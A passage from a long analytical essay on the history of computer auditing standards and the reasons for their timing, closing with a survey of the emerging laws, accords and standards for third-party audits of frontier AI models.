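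The researchers randomly varied only the quality of the specialist. Half of the seniors read that the specialist had four years of experience, had trained on the client's system, and had done very effective work for a colleague. The others read that the specialist had eight months of experience and no training on the system, and that the colleague had been less satisfied. The specialist's conclusion was the same in both versions.

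Seniors with the weak specialist rated the specialist's tests at 4.0 out of 10, compared with 7.9 among seniors with the strong one. The first group also assessed control risk as higher, at 59 percent on average compared with 48 percent. So they gave less weight to reassuring evidence when it came from an unqualified person.

The seniors' own knowledge of computerized accounting mattered about as much. The researchers measured it with five questions and divided the seniors at the median. Those with more expertise assessed control risk at 60 percent, compared with 47 percent for those with less. General audit experience made no significant difference, so a few more years of it apparently did not make up for knowing less about systems.

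In the audit risk model, this 13-point gap would not have a large effect on testing. With audit risk at 5 percent and inherent risk at 100 percent, detection risk could be about 8.4 percent for the more expert group and 10.7 percent for the less expert one. At the error rate in the earlier sampling example, the more expert group would need to test 49 entries and the less expert group 44. Testing five more entries would do little to help auditors find a faulty data transfer that nobody had thought to look for.

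The more important difference was in how many risks the seniors identified. With the weak specialist, the more expert seniors listed an average of 4.8 risks connected with the new system, and the less expert ones listed 2.2. With the strong specialist, the averages were 3.4 and 2.3, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. The less expert seniors listed about the same number of risks whether or not they could trust the specialist.

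Their plans followed the same pattern. When the specialist was weak, the more expert seniors added more procedures and hours than the less expert ones and gave more of the work to senior staff. A panel of experienced auditors also rated their plans more effective. These gaps were smaller when the specialist was strong. The less expert seniors had raised their risk assessments when the specialist was weak, but they tended to stay closer to the previous year's plan, apparently because they didn't know what else to test.

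The evidence for this last step is fairly weak. The interactions between the specialist's quality and the senior's expertise only just reached, or narrowly missed, the usual threshold for statistical significance. No such interaction appeared for the risk assessments, or for how much of the work the seniors scheduled after the year-end. The seniors also could not consult a manager, who in a real audit might have noticed that the plan was too thin. The researchers planted no error in the client's accounts, so nobody can say whether the better-rated plans would have caught one.

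### Whether auditors know their own limits

Brazel and Agoglia measured expertise by asking the seniors to rate themselves, for example on whether they had more training in complex accounting systems than other seniors at their firm. The surveys of the 1970s also relied on self-assessment, and the experiment gives some idea of how far to trust it.

The self-ratings had some connection to ability. Seniors who rated themselves higher identified more risks, and although confidence alone might have led them to write longer lists, the panel also judged their plans to be better when the specialist was weak. Self-ratings therefore seem good enough to divide a group of auditors into a stronger and a weaker half.

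They are less useful for deciding whether auditors as a whole are competent. The median score was 3.0 on an eight-point scale, or "somewhat disagree", so the typical senior claimed to have less experience with complex systems than colleagues in the same job. If the seniors were typical of their firms, this can't have been accurate for most of them, and they may have underrated themselves.

Asking auditors what they have done is more reliable than asking how good they are, provided that somebody checks some of the answers. The 1977 study asked what organizations did in practice and sent people to 45 of them to check. Even so, the questionnaire reached chief auditors through their chief executives, which gave them good reason to describe their departments favorably. That makes the survey's gloomy findings more credible, although auditors who wanted larger budgets might have exaggerated the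 problems.

Firms did not seem to match seniors to clients by expertise. Brazel and Agoglia asked the seniors how likely they were to work for a client like the imaginary one, and the more expert seniors gave about the same answers as the less expert ones. The seniors also said that the quality of computer specialists varied a lot, rating the variation 6.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 10. A weak specialist could therefore easily end up working with a senior who was unable to compensate.

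### What the audit files show

The files of finished audits record what auditors did when they had real clients, budgets and deadlines. In *The Influence Of Information Technology Control Activities On The Financial Statement Audit*, Daigle, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008) studied 60 audits from 1996 to 1999, chosen at random from the files of one office of a Big 4 accounting firm. The clients were biotechnology and high-technology companies that depended heavily on computers.

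At this firm, computer specialists rated each client's general controls and application controls as weak, moderate or strong. The financial auditors then assessed control risk as low, medium or high. Under the standards, strong computer controls should have led to a lower assessment of control risk and therefore to less testing.

Clients with stronger computer controls had lower assessed control risk, with correlations of −0.65 for general controls and −0.74 for application controls. The specialists had rated the controls first, so the financial auditors were probably using those ratings to assess risk.

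The connection with audit hours is harder to see. The simple correlation between hours and the strength of controls was almost zero, at 0.03 for general controls and −0.02 for application controls. But larger clients took far more hours to audit and also tended to have stronger controls, so the effect of size could have hidden the effect of controls. The researchers therefore estimated an equation that adjusts for size:

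log(hours) = constant − 0.285 × general controls − 0.170 × application controls + 0.592 × log(assets) + smaller adjustments

The ratings run from 1 for weak to 3 for strong. One step up in general controls reduces hours by about 25 percent, because the equation uses logarithms and the step multiplies hours by e^−0.285, or 0.75. The paper gives 28.5 percent because it treats the coefficients as percentages, which is only approximately right. For application controls the reduction is about 16 percent, and the evidence for it is weak.

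The difference is larger when both ratings rise by one step. Daigle and colleagues add the coefficients and report that hours fall by 46 percent and fees by 52 percent, but the correct figures from their equations are about 37 percent and 41 percent. The median audit in the sample took 695 hours, so a company of the same size with controls one step stronger on both measures might have needed about 440 hours.

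The paper treats these savings as a benefit of good controls, and they may be. But the study measured only how much work the auditors did, not whether they did enough. If the specialists' ratings had been too generous, the hours would have fallen in the same way and the audits would have been worse. All 60 clients received clean opinions, and none later had to restate its accounts, so there were no known failures to compare with the successes.

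The sample also came from an unusual office. The firm considered clients' computer controls before SAS 94 required it to, and it separated the specialists' ratings from the financial auditors' assessments. The study shows that the risk model could work roughly as intended in a firm that took computer controls seriously, but other firms may have been less careful.

Earlier research on audit files had not settled whether auditors adjusted their work to a client's controls. According to Daigle and colleagues, auditors in experiments consistently took controls into account when they planned their tests. But of the 12 studies of real audits that the paper lists, six found a significant connection between controls and audit work or fees, and six found none. Daigle and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies were weakened by collecting ratings of controls through surveys, outside the audit itself.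 Their own study took the ratings from the audit files.

Brazel and Agoglia's experiment suggests another explanation. Their less expert seniors recognized the higher risk but largely kept to last year's plan. If many real auditors do the same, a study of audit files will find that risk assessments vary between clients but hours hardly respond to them. Fixed budgets would have a similar effect, because in practice, unlike in an experiment, somebody has to pay for the extra hours.

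### Control weaknesses and accounting errors after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave researchers new data by requiring listed companies to report material weaknesses in their internal control, which are flaws serious enough that a material misstatement could reasonably get through. Brazel and Agoglia noted that companies soon named inadequate system controls as a chief source of these weaknesses.

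Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, found that companies with computer-related weaknesses reported more weaknesses of other kinds, and more misstatements, than companies whose weaknesses did not involve computers. This fits GAO's 1979 warning that a fault in a shared system spreads to everything that uses it.

It does not establish that the computer faults caused the errors. A badly run company may neglect both its software and its accounting staff. The data are also partly circular, because auditors treat a material misstatement that the company failed to catch as a sign of a material weakness. Suppose two companies have equally poor control over program changes, but only one suffers an error that its auditor discovers. That company is more likely to report a weakness. Reported weaknesses and errors would then appear together in the data even though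 the two companies' controls were no different.

### What inspectors find

Regulators can look at individual audits in more detail than researchers usually can. Inspectors from the PCAOB read the files of selected audits and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2025 the board's staff reported that firms lacked enough evidence in 39 percent of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46 percent a year earlier. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent.

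These percentages cover all kinds of deficiency, not only those involving computers. They are a poor guide to audits in general, because inspectors choose many of the files on the basis of risk. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. An auditor who accepts a sales report from the client's system without testing it has too little evidence, even if every figure in the report is correct.

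PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors relying on reports of this kind without checking that they are accurate and complete. Equity Funding's auditors made a cruder version of the same mistake when they accepted the company's list of loans. The standards now explicitly require auditors to test such information.

The PCAOB has also warned that auditors may not test controls in computer systems adequately. *Sox 404(B) audits* studied how auditors examine the last steps in preparing a company's accounts. The auditors interviewed relied heavily on walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a single transaction from beginning to end. This is a reason for concern because one transaction can show that a procedure for a manager's approval exists, but not that the manager followed it all year.

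Walkthroughs are easier to defend for automated controls because, as Davis had argued, an unchanged program treats similar transactions alike. An auditor who carefully tests the general controls over program changes can therefore reasonably test less elsewhere.

There is less evidence about auditors' own use of new technology. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected the quality of their audits. A firm might therefore know how many of its teams used a tool but not whether it helped them catch more errors. The finding is not evidence that the tools made audits worse.

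### The errors that nobody found

No one can tell from this research how many misstatements auditors missed because they didn't understand a client's computer. The surveys recorded what people said they did, the experiments didn't use real accounts, and the files contain only the errors that somebody noticed. An inspector can find that an auditor skipped a test, but usually can't say what the test would have shown.

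Two teams could estimate the number by auditing the same accounts separately. If one team finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common, the second team has found half of the first team's errors. If it has also found half of all errors, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain undetected.

This calculation assumes that one team's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. For computerized accounts, that assumption is likely to be false. If a program drops certain sales before printing any report, and both teams work from the reports, both will miss those sales. The estimate would then be too low, and it would leave out the errors that auditing around the computer is worst at finding.

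## What brought reform: scandal, law, lost paper trails and rival professions

Nobody knew how many errors auditors were missing in computerized accounts, so the profession can't have written new rules because it saw that number rising. Several other explanations are possible, and each predicts something about when the rules should have appeared and what they should have covered.

| Explanation | When rules should appear | What they should cover |
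|---|---|---|
| Scandal and litigation | Soon after a major fraud or a run of lawsuits | The weakness that the fraud exposed |
| Legislation | Soon after an act of Congress, or a serious threat of one | The duties in the act |
| Disappearing evidence | As companies stop printing detailed records | How to preserve evidence, and what to do without it |
| Better tools | After auditors can build or buy them | How to use the tools |
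| Rival professions | After a rival group organizes | Who may do the work and who supervises it |
| Government as a user of records | Early, and first for the government's own purposes | Traceable records and access to them |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can confirm one. An event in 1973 can't have started work that was already under way in 1970, though it may have sped that work up.

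### Whether the scandal produced SAS 3

Popular histories of computer auditing often treat the Equity Funding fraud as a turning point. It became public in March 1973, and the AICPA issued SAS 3, its first standard on computers, in December 1974.

But the AICPA had taken up the subject much earlier. In March 1966 its president, Robert Trueblood, appointed the task force behind Davis's book. From 1970 to 1972 another committee worked on preferred practices for auditing computer installations, and its successor finished the AICPA guide on service centers in November 1973. Kenneth Stringer of Haskins & Sells, who had served on the 1966 task force, was on the committee that wrote the auditing standards by about 1971, so that committee had a computer expert before the scandal.

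The accounting profession was also working on computer controls before the fraud came to light in 1973. The manual summarized in Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973) has a 1972 copyright, although the firm revised the summary six months after the fraud came to light. The Dutch national accounting institute devoted its first numbered publication, in 1970, to the effect of computers on internal control, according to *Automation and IT Audit*, a history in Compact, the house journal of KPMG's Dutch practice. The Canadian institute published its control guidelines in the same year.

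All of these publications were advice, so they don't prove that the AICPA had begun drafting a binding standard before March 1973. Nemec (1974) reported in *Theory & Practice* that the AICPA mailed the first draft of SAS 3 for comment at the end of July 1974, sixteen months after the scandal broke. The AICPA does not seem to have published any earlier drafts or minutes. If the committee needed a year to prepare that draft, it started after the scandal broke, but if it needed eighteen months, it started in about January 1973, before anyone outside the company knew.

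The AICPA took about five months to turn the first draft of the computer standard into a final text. By comparison, it circulated a draft standard on the wording of audit reports in August 1973, revised it substantially and circulated it again the following May. Perhaps few people objected to the computer standard after years of committee work, or perhaps the scandal put the AICPA in a hurry.

The content of SAS 3 is better evidence. According to Nemec, the draft warned that someone could change a computer system without leaving visible evidence and use it to record spurious transactions. That fits Equity Funding, but it fits the overdraft fraud in Davis's 1968 book even better. The draft also acknowledged that computers can improve control, because they don't get tired or careless. It mainly required auditors to understand the system's controls. Such controls help against a dishonest clerk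 or programmer, but much less against senior managers who can order everyone to ignore them.

SAS 3 does not appear to have been the AICPA's response to Equity Funding. A response would probably have dealt with dishonest managers, as two other AICPA standards did. SAS 6, in 1975, covered dealings between related parties, such as a company and a firm it secretly controls. SAS 16, in 1977, replaced the passage on fraud that the AICPA's Equity Funding committee had wanted rewritten. That committee's report, dated two months after SAS 3, recommended no new standards for computerized records, and its conclusions on computers do not mention SAS 3. This would be odd if the AICPA had written SAS 3 because of the scandal.

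The scandal therefore probably brought SAS 3 forward, perhaps by a year or two, and did little to shape it. The profession already had the people and the ideas, and would probably have issued a similar standard in the 1970s anyway.

### What lawsuits encouraged auditors to do

Litigation gave auditors reasons both to want standards and to avoid them. *Accountants Liability*, a September 1974 memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, described a ruling on audits of a brokerage firm. The court judged the accountant by the standard of care that generally prevailed in the profession when the audits were done. This test favors a profession that is slow to change, because if few auditors tested computer controls in 1970, an auditor who tested none was following normal practice.

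But the court also held that an auditor who negligently missed a material weakness in internal accounting controls had not met auditing standards. It added that inadequate standards would not bind a court. Auditors therefore could not rely on gaps in the rules to protect them, and with a clear standard a firm would at least know what it had to do to defend itself.

Auditors or their insurers contributed $39 million to the Equity Funding settlement, according to an AICPA statement reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Accounting and Auditing Practices and Procedures* (1977). The statement also listed extensive litigation and greater vigilance by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) among the reasons firms had strengthened their quality controls at great cost. The AICPA was defending its members and had reason to emphasize their improvements, but the claim is plausible because a firm facing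 losses of this size had good reason to examine its clients' computers more closely, whether or not a standard required it.

In 1976 the Supreme Court made some of these cases harder to win by ruling in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* that investors suing under the main federal rule against securities fraud had to show more than negligence. The AICPA still went on to issue SAS 48 and SAS 55. If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason for new standards, it might have issued them more slowly after the ruling. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because investors could still sue auditors under other laws.

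### Critics in the Senate and the Cohen Commission

The AICPA's statement was a reply to *The Accounting Establishment*, a study released in December 1976 by the staff of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Lee Metcalf of Montana. The staff charged that the eight largest accounting firms dominated the AICPA and, through it, the writing of accounting rules. They also charged that the SEC had abandoned its duty to write those rules itself, and that auditors were not independent of their clients. They proposed much tighter federal control.

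According to the reply in the U.S. Senate volume, the eight big firms held 8 of the 21 seats on the committee that set auditing standards, and a proposal needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to pass. This is a good answer to the charge that the firms could pass whatever they wanted, but their eight votes were exactly enough to block a proposal. The AICPA said the firms often disagreed, which would have made a joint veto unlikely. Nothing in the record suggests they used one to delay a standard on computers.

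The AICPA organized its reply around eight questions, none of them about computers. The threat from Congress seems to have changed the profession's institutions more than its rules for computerized accounts. In 1977 the AICPA set up a program in which accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. In 1978 it replaced its standards committee with the Auditing Standards Board, which later wrote SAS 48 and its successors.

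In October 1974, two years before the Senate study, the AICPA appointed a Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities under Manuel Cohen, a former SEC chairman. Only three of the seven members were practicing accountants. In its final report, in 1978, the Cohen Commission described a gap between what the public expected of auditors and what auditors were doing, and placed much of the burden of closing it on the profession.

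One of its proposals, which GAO quoted in 1979, was that auditors review and test the whole accounting control system. The AICPA took ten years to adopt a milder rule, SAS 55, which required auditors to understand the controls in every audit but not to test them. It adopted SAS 55 in 1988 as one of nine standards meant to narrow the gap, after a series of bank and business failures and more hearings in Congress. Public pressure therefore explains SAS 55 better than it explains SAS 3. Auditors of large listed companies did not have to test controls every year until Congress required it.

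### The acts of 1977 and 2002

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act became law in December 1977, after several hundred American companies had admitted making questionable payments, many of which they had hidden with false records. The act prohibited bribing foreign officials. It also required companies with publicly traded securities to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books, and to have enough internal accounting controls to give reasonable assurance of the following:

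- Employees carry out transactions as management has authorized.
- The company records transactions well enough to prepare its financial statements and keep track of its assets.
- People have access to assets only as management has authorized.
- The company compares its recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

Congress took this list almost word for word from the AICPA's auditing standards. The list did not mention computers, but a company that kept its accounts on one could hardly comply without general controls. If a programmer could change the payroll file without approval, the company could not be sure that it was paying only what management had authorized.

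The act applied to companies but not to their auditors, who could still choose not to test a client's controls. But it gave managers a legal reason to hire internal auditors or outside firms to check whether the controls worked. In 1979 the SEC proposed that managers report publicly on their controls and that auditors examine those reports. It withdrew the plan in 1980 after many companies objected. Congress imposed a similar requirement on large banks in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, but did not impose one on listed companies in general until 2002.

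The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' reports and take responsibility for internal controls. Section 404 required managers to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and auditors to give their own opinion on it. Larger companies had to comply from late 2004. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the requirement to get an auditor's opinion on internal control.

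This made the controls themselves a subject of the audit. Suppose a company makes 300 program changes in a year, and 30 of them lack the required approval. An auditor who examines 25 at random has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of the 30. Before 2004, the auditor could then test more of the recorded amounts, warn the board privately and give a clean opinion on the accounts. Under section 404, if the weakness is material, the auditor has to report publicly that the company's controls are ineffective, even if every figure in the accounts is right.

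Legislation is therefore a strong explanation for what auditors did after 2004 but a weak one for the computer standards themselves. SAS 94 came out in the spring of 2001, several months before Enron collapsed, and it already covered cases where substantive tests might not be enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made testing computer controls an annual duty at the larger companies, where auditors had previously done it only when the evidence required it.

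### Evidence that disappeared and tools that replaced it

The loss of readable evidence best explains the content of the later standards. The rules became stricter from SAS 48 through SAS 94 as clients gave up paper, and this can be explained without a scandal about electronic evidence.

Auditors had seen the problem coming. Price Waterhouse wrote its booklet on the audit trail when companies had only limited experience of machines like the RAMAC. Foresight was apparently not enough to bring reform, and the number of affected clients probably mattered more. If five of a firm's 500 clients have stopped printing detailed records, the partners can handle each case individually, but if 200 have, the firm needs a method that ordinary staff can follow and will want other firms to accept it too.

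Audit software let auditors read files that nobody had printed. At first, an auditor who wanted to search a client's tape needed a program written for that tape. If the program took 150 hours to write and test and saved 40 hours a year, the auditor would not recover that time until the fourth year, and only if the client didn't change its file layout. General-purpose packages could read many clients' files once the auditor had described the layout. If a package took 10 hours to set up and saved the same 40 hours a year, the auditor would save a net 30 hours in the first year.

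Haskins & Sells introduced the best-known early audit software package, Auditape, in the late 1960s. Davis listed uses for such programs, including checking totals, selecting accounts to confirm and printing the letters, and comparing copies of the same data in separate files. The large firms and several software companies soon had their own packages. In the 1980s similar programs appeared for personal computers, so auditors no longer had to run them on the client's machine.

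Some tools examined the client's program instead of its files. The Dutch firm that later became part of KPMG set up a department with its own programmers in 1971. According to Compact, it developed a tool that identified which branches of a program a set of test cases had not reached. If a payroll program had 40 branches and the test transactions ran through 34, the auditor would know that six remained untested. The tool addressed a serious weakness of test data, but it was most useful while a program was still in development.

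Audit software arrived in time to influence SAS 3, but its main effect may have been to reduce the need for the standard. Most packages made substantive tests less work, and an auditor who can easily check every balance in a file has less reason to study the program that produced it. SAS 3 was mainly about understanding controls, which makes it less likely that software inspired it. The idea that software prompted reform fits the 2024 PCAOB amendments on analyzing electronic information much better, but they came more than half a century after Auditape.

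### Competition for the work

In 1969 a small group of auditors founded the EDP Auditors Association, which became the Information Systems Audit and Control Association (ISACA) in 1994. They wanted a central source of guidance on controls in computer systems. The association created the Certified Information Systems Auditor certificate in 1978 and held the first examination in 1981. Accountants and non-accountants could both earn it, so a person could now have a recognized qualification in auditing computers without being a CPA.

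*The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, offers a way to interpret this. Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognized right to do a certain kind of work. New technology creates tasks that nobody clearly owns, and a profession can claim them if its knowledge is abstract enough to redefine the new problem as a version of an old one. These contests may end with one profession in full control, with the work divided, or with one group supervising another.

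Much of the record fits this theory. Accountants classified computers under internal control, which was already their subject. Davis's argument that auditing standards stay the same whatever machine keeps the books is the kind of abstraction Abbott meant. SAS 48 then put computer specialists under the auditor's supervision. Two months later, in September 1984, the chairman of the AICPA asked its technology subcommittee for the report that criticized the profession's "catch-up posture". The subcommittee urged the AICPA to identify new services its members could sell.

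Competition can't have started the reform, however, because the AICPA appointed its task force three years before the rival association existed. The rival was also weak for a long time. In 1977 only 15 percent of corporations in one poll had a computer audit function, according to ISACA's *Computer Technology and Auditing*. And federal securities law reserved the audit of a listed company's accounts for independent accountants, so computer auditors could not take over the whole job. The rule in SAS 48 also has a simpler reason, which is that whoever signs the opinion is responsible for it and needs to supervise the people whose work supports it.

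The theory explains the division of labor better than it explains the timing. Accountants still signed the audits, while specialists did more and more of the underlying work. This arrangement lasted but kept causing friction. In 2001 Compact published an article questioning whether Dutch accountants should keep undivided responsibility for an audit, and Compact's own history describes the article's effect on the profession as a bombshell.

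### Making companies auditable

Government agencies needed reliable records for their own purposes, and they acted before the AICPA did. The tax authority set its requirements for computerized records in 1964, ten years before SAS 3, and GAO's rules for government audits took effect four and a half years before SAS 48. The tax authority could order companies to keep certain records, whereas the AICPA could only tell auditors what to do when the records were missing. The AICPA also needed two-thirds of a committee of accountants to agree, and neither agency had that requirement.

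In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a wider version of this process. He argued that auditors need something to check, so organizations create systems and files for them. Auditors then spend more time examining an organization's controls over its work and less time examining the work itself. When an audit fails, people usually demand more or better auditing, and few ask whether auditing was the right remedy.

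Power's argument fits several developments better than the other explanations do. SAS 48 led auditors to ask clients to keep data they might otherwise have deleted. Service centers began to organize their controls around the reports that their customers' auditors wanted, and technology companies now do the same for SOC 2. Section 404 led listed companies to write down thousands of procedures so that someone could test them. An extreme example is Equity Funding, which had an office for forging files.

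Companies also had practical reasons to make these changes, beyond keeping up appearances. A log of program changes helps an auditor, but it also helps a manager find out why yesterday's invoices were wrong. The argument is hard to test because good management and preparation for an audit often produce the same documents. It also does little to explain why the AICPA issued a standard in 1974 and not in 1968, but it is more useful for explaining why computer auditing later spread so far beyond financial statements.

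### The case for waiting

Defenders of the profession can argue that it was right to wait until practice had settled. When Price Waterhouse studied the early disk machines, it concluded that nobody could specify procedures for every situation or anticipate how the machines would develop. In 1968, Davis's task force was still looking for a consensus among experts. A binding rule from the late 1950s might have required every company to print a full journal of its transactions. That would have preserved the audit trail at great expense, and companies would have spent the next decade asking for exemptions.

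Requiring a method also carried a legal risk. If the AICPA had required one that later proved unreliable, auditors who followed it would have done poor audits, and a court might have faulted those who used something better. Mistaken advice does less harm because auditors are free to ignore it.

This defense is convincing for detailed procedures but much less so for general duties. Without knowing how computers would develop, the AICPA could still have required auditors to find out what a client's program did and who could change it. The tax authority and Haskins & Sells had both done something similar by 1965. The ideas also lasted. SAS 48 replaced SAS 3 after ten years but extended its approach, and auditors still divide computer controls into general and application controls. An early standard limited to such principles would probably have needed later additions but few reversals.

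The AICPA's reply in the U.S. Senate volume includes an example of how waiting for new rules can harm investors. When franchising became common, companies used the existing accounting rules to count fees payable in future years as immediate income. Until the AICPA issued a guide, accountants relied on rules that nobody had designed for the new business, and investors read inflated profits. The AICPA presented this as a normal stage in the development of standards, which it may be.

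Waiting was reasonable until about 1968 because few auditors had much experience with computers and most systems still printed their records. After that, the AICPA had Davis's book to build on, but it took six years to issue SAS 3 and another ten to require auditors to consider the computer when planning an audit. Uncertainty about technology is a poor excuse for the ten-year delay, because auditors could have asked how a client used its computer without knowing how computers would change.

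## Third-party AI assurance: the rules and standards now forming

Developers of the most advanced large language models, known as frontier models, still mostly assess themselves, four years after ChatGPT brought large language models into wide use. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to test their models or disclose how they manage risks, but not to undergo regular independent audits. An EU code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to outside evaluation. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and members of Congress have proposed requiring outside assessment.

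### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations in training. The developer has to evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. However, the developer can do all of this with its own staff.

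The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 goes further by committing signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed in full, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because the field is so small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They also note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

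Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

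This is a strong form of outside assessment because the Commission chooses the assessor. But it is an investigative power, so a developer that attracts no suspicion may never be evaluated. EU lawmakers already had a stricter precedent in the Digital Services Act, which since 2023 has required the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

Another part of the AI Act covers systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending, but even there most developers may check their own compliance. The Act requires a check by an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed one. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

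### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Both documents must cover the use of outside assessors, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

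The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for a company above the threshold. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's published framework says it tests every model for help with biological weapons and the company then skips a test, the state can penalize it. But outsiders who can't see the company's records may never learn that it skipped the test.

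New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's law and, like that law, does not require an independent audit. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers implement and publish.

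New York City does require independent audits, but for a much narrower purpose. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to screen job applicants have had to get a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates whether the tool favors applicants of one sex, race or ethnicity over others. The employer pays for the audit and can be fined up to $500 for a first failure to get one, with higher fines possible after that. The city passed this law in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and it does not cover dangers such as cyberattacks.

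### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
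- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. But the signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually have good reason to make the four steps compulsory, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

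In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until December 31, 2026, to hire its external auditor and form its internal team, and until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

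The auditors may therefore start assessing the companies' controls before the companies have settled the standards for those controls. The companies will write the standards, and will presumably choose the auditors, pay them, and decide how much access they get. A company that fails its audit faces no penalty under the accord, although its board would at least have the auditor's findings in writing.

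### The bills before Congress

Two weeks before the companies signed the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), the groups argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

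The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from the summer of 2026, would have made developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer and included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

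*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations for assessments.

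The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released to the public. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. The government's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

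The bills differ mainly over whether government or private organizations should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private assessment industry. It also warns that a requirement to test before release will be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, has enough staff and tools to keep up.

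Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues for private assessors. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, he said that AI moves faster than any law can and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for results. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because experts are hard to recruit on government salaries.

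The recruitment problem is real, but the market has only five developers. An assessor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its frontier business, which gives each client considerable power over it. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for income, though they could face political pressure to approve or block a model.

### Voluntary standards and a British profession

Any organization that develops or uses AI can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers the organization's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside certifying body examines the documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The organization picks and pays the certifying body,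 and the penalty for failure is losing the certificate or not getting one.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifying bodies. It adds requirements, including some on auditors' knowledge of AI, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to approve.

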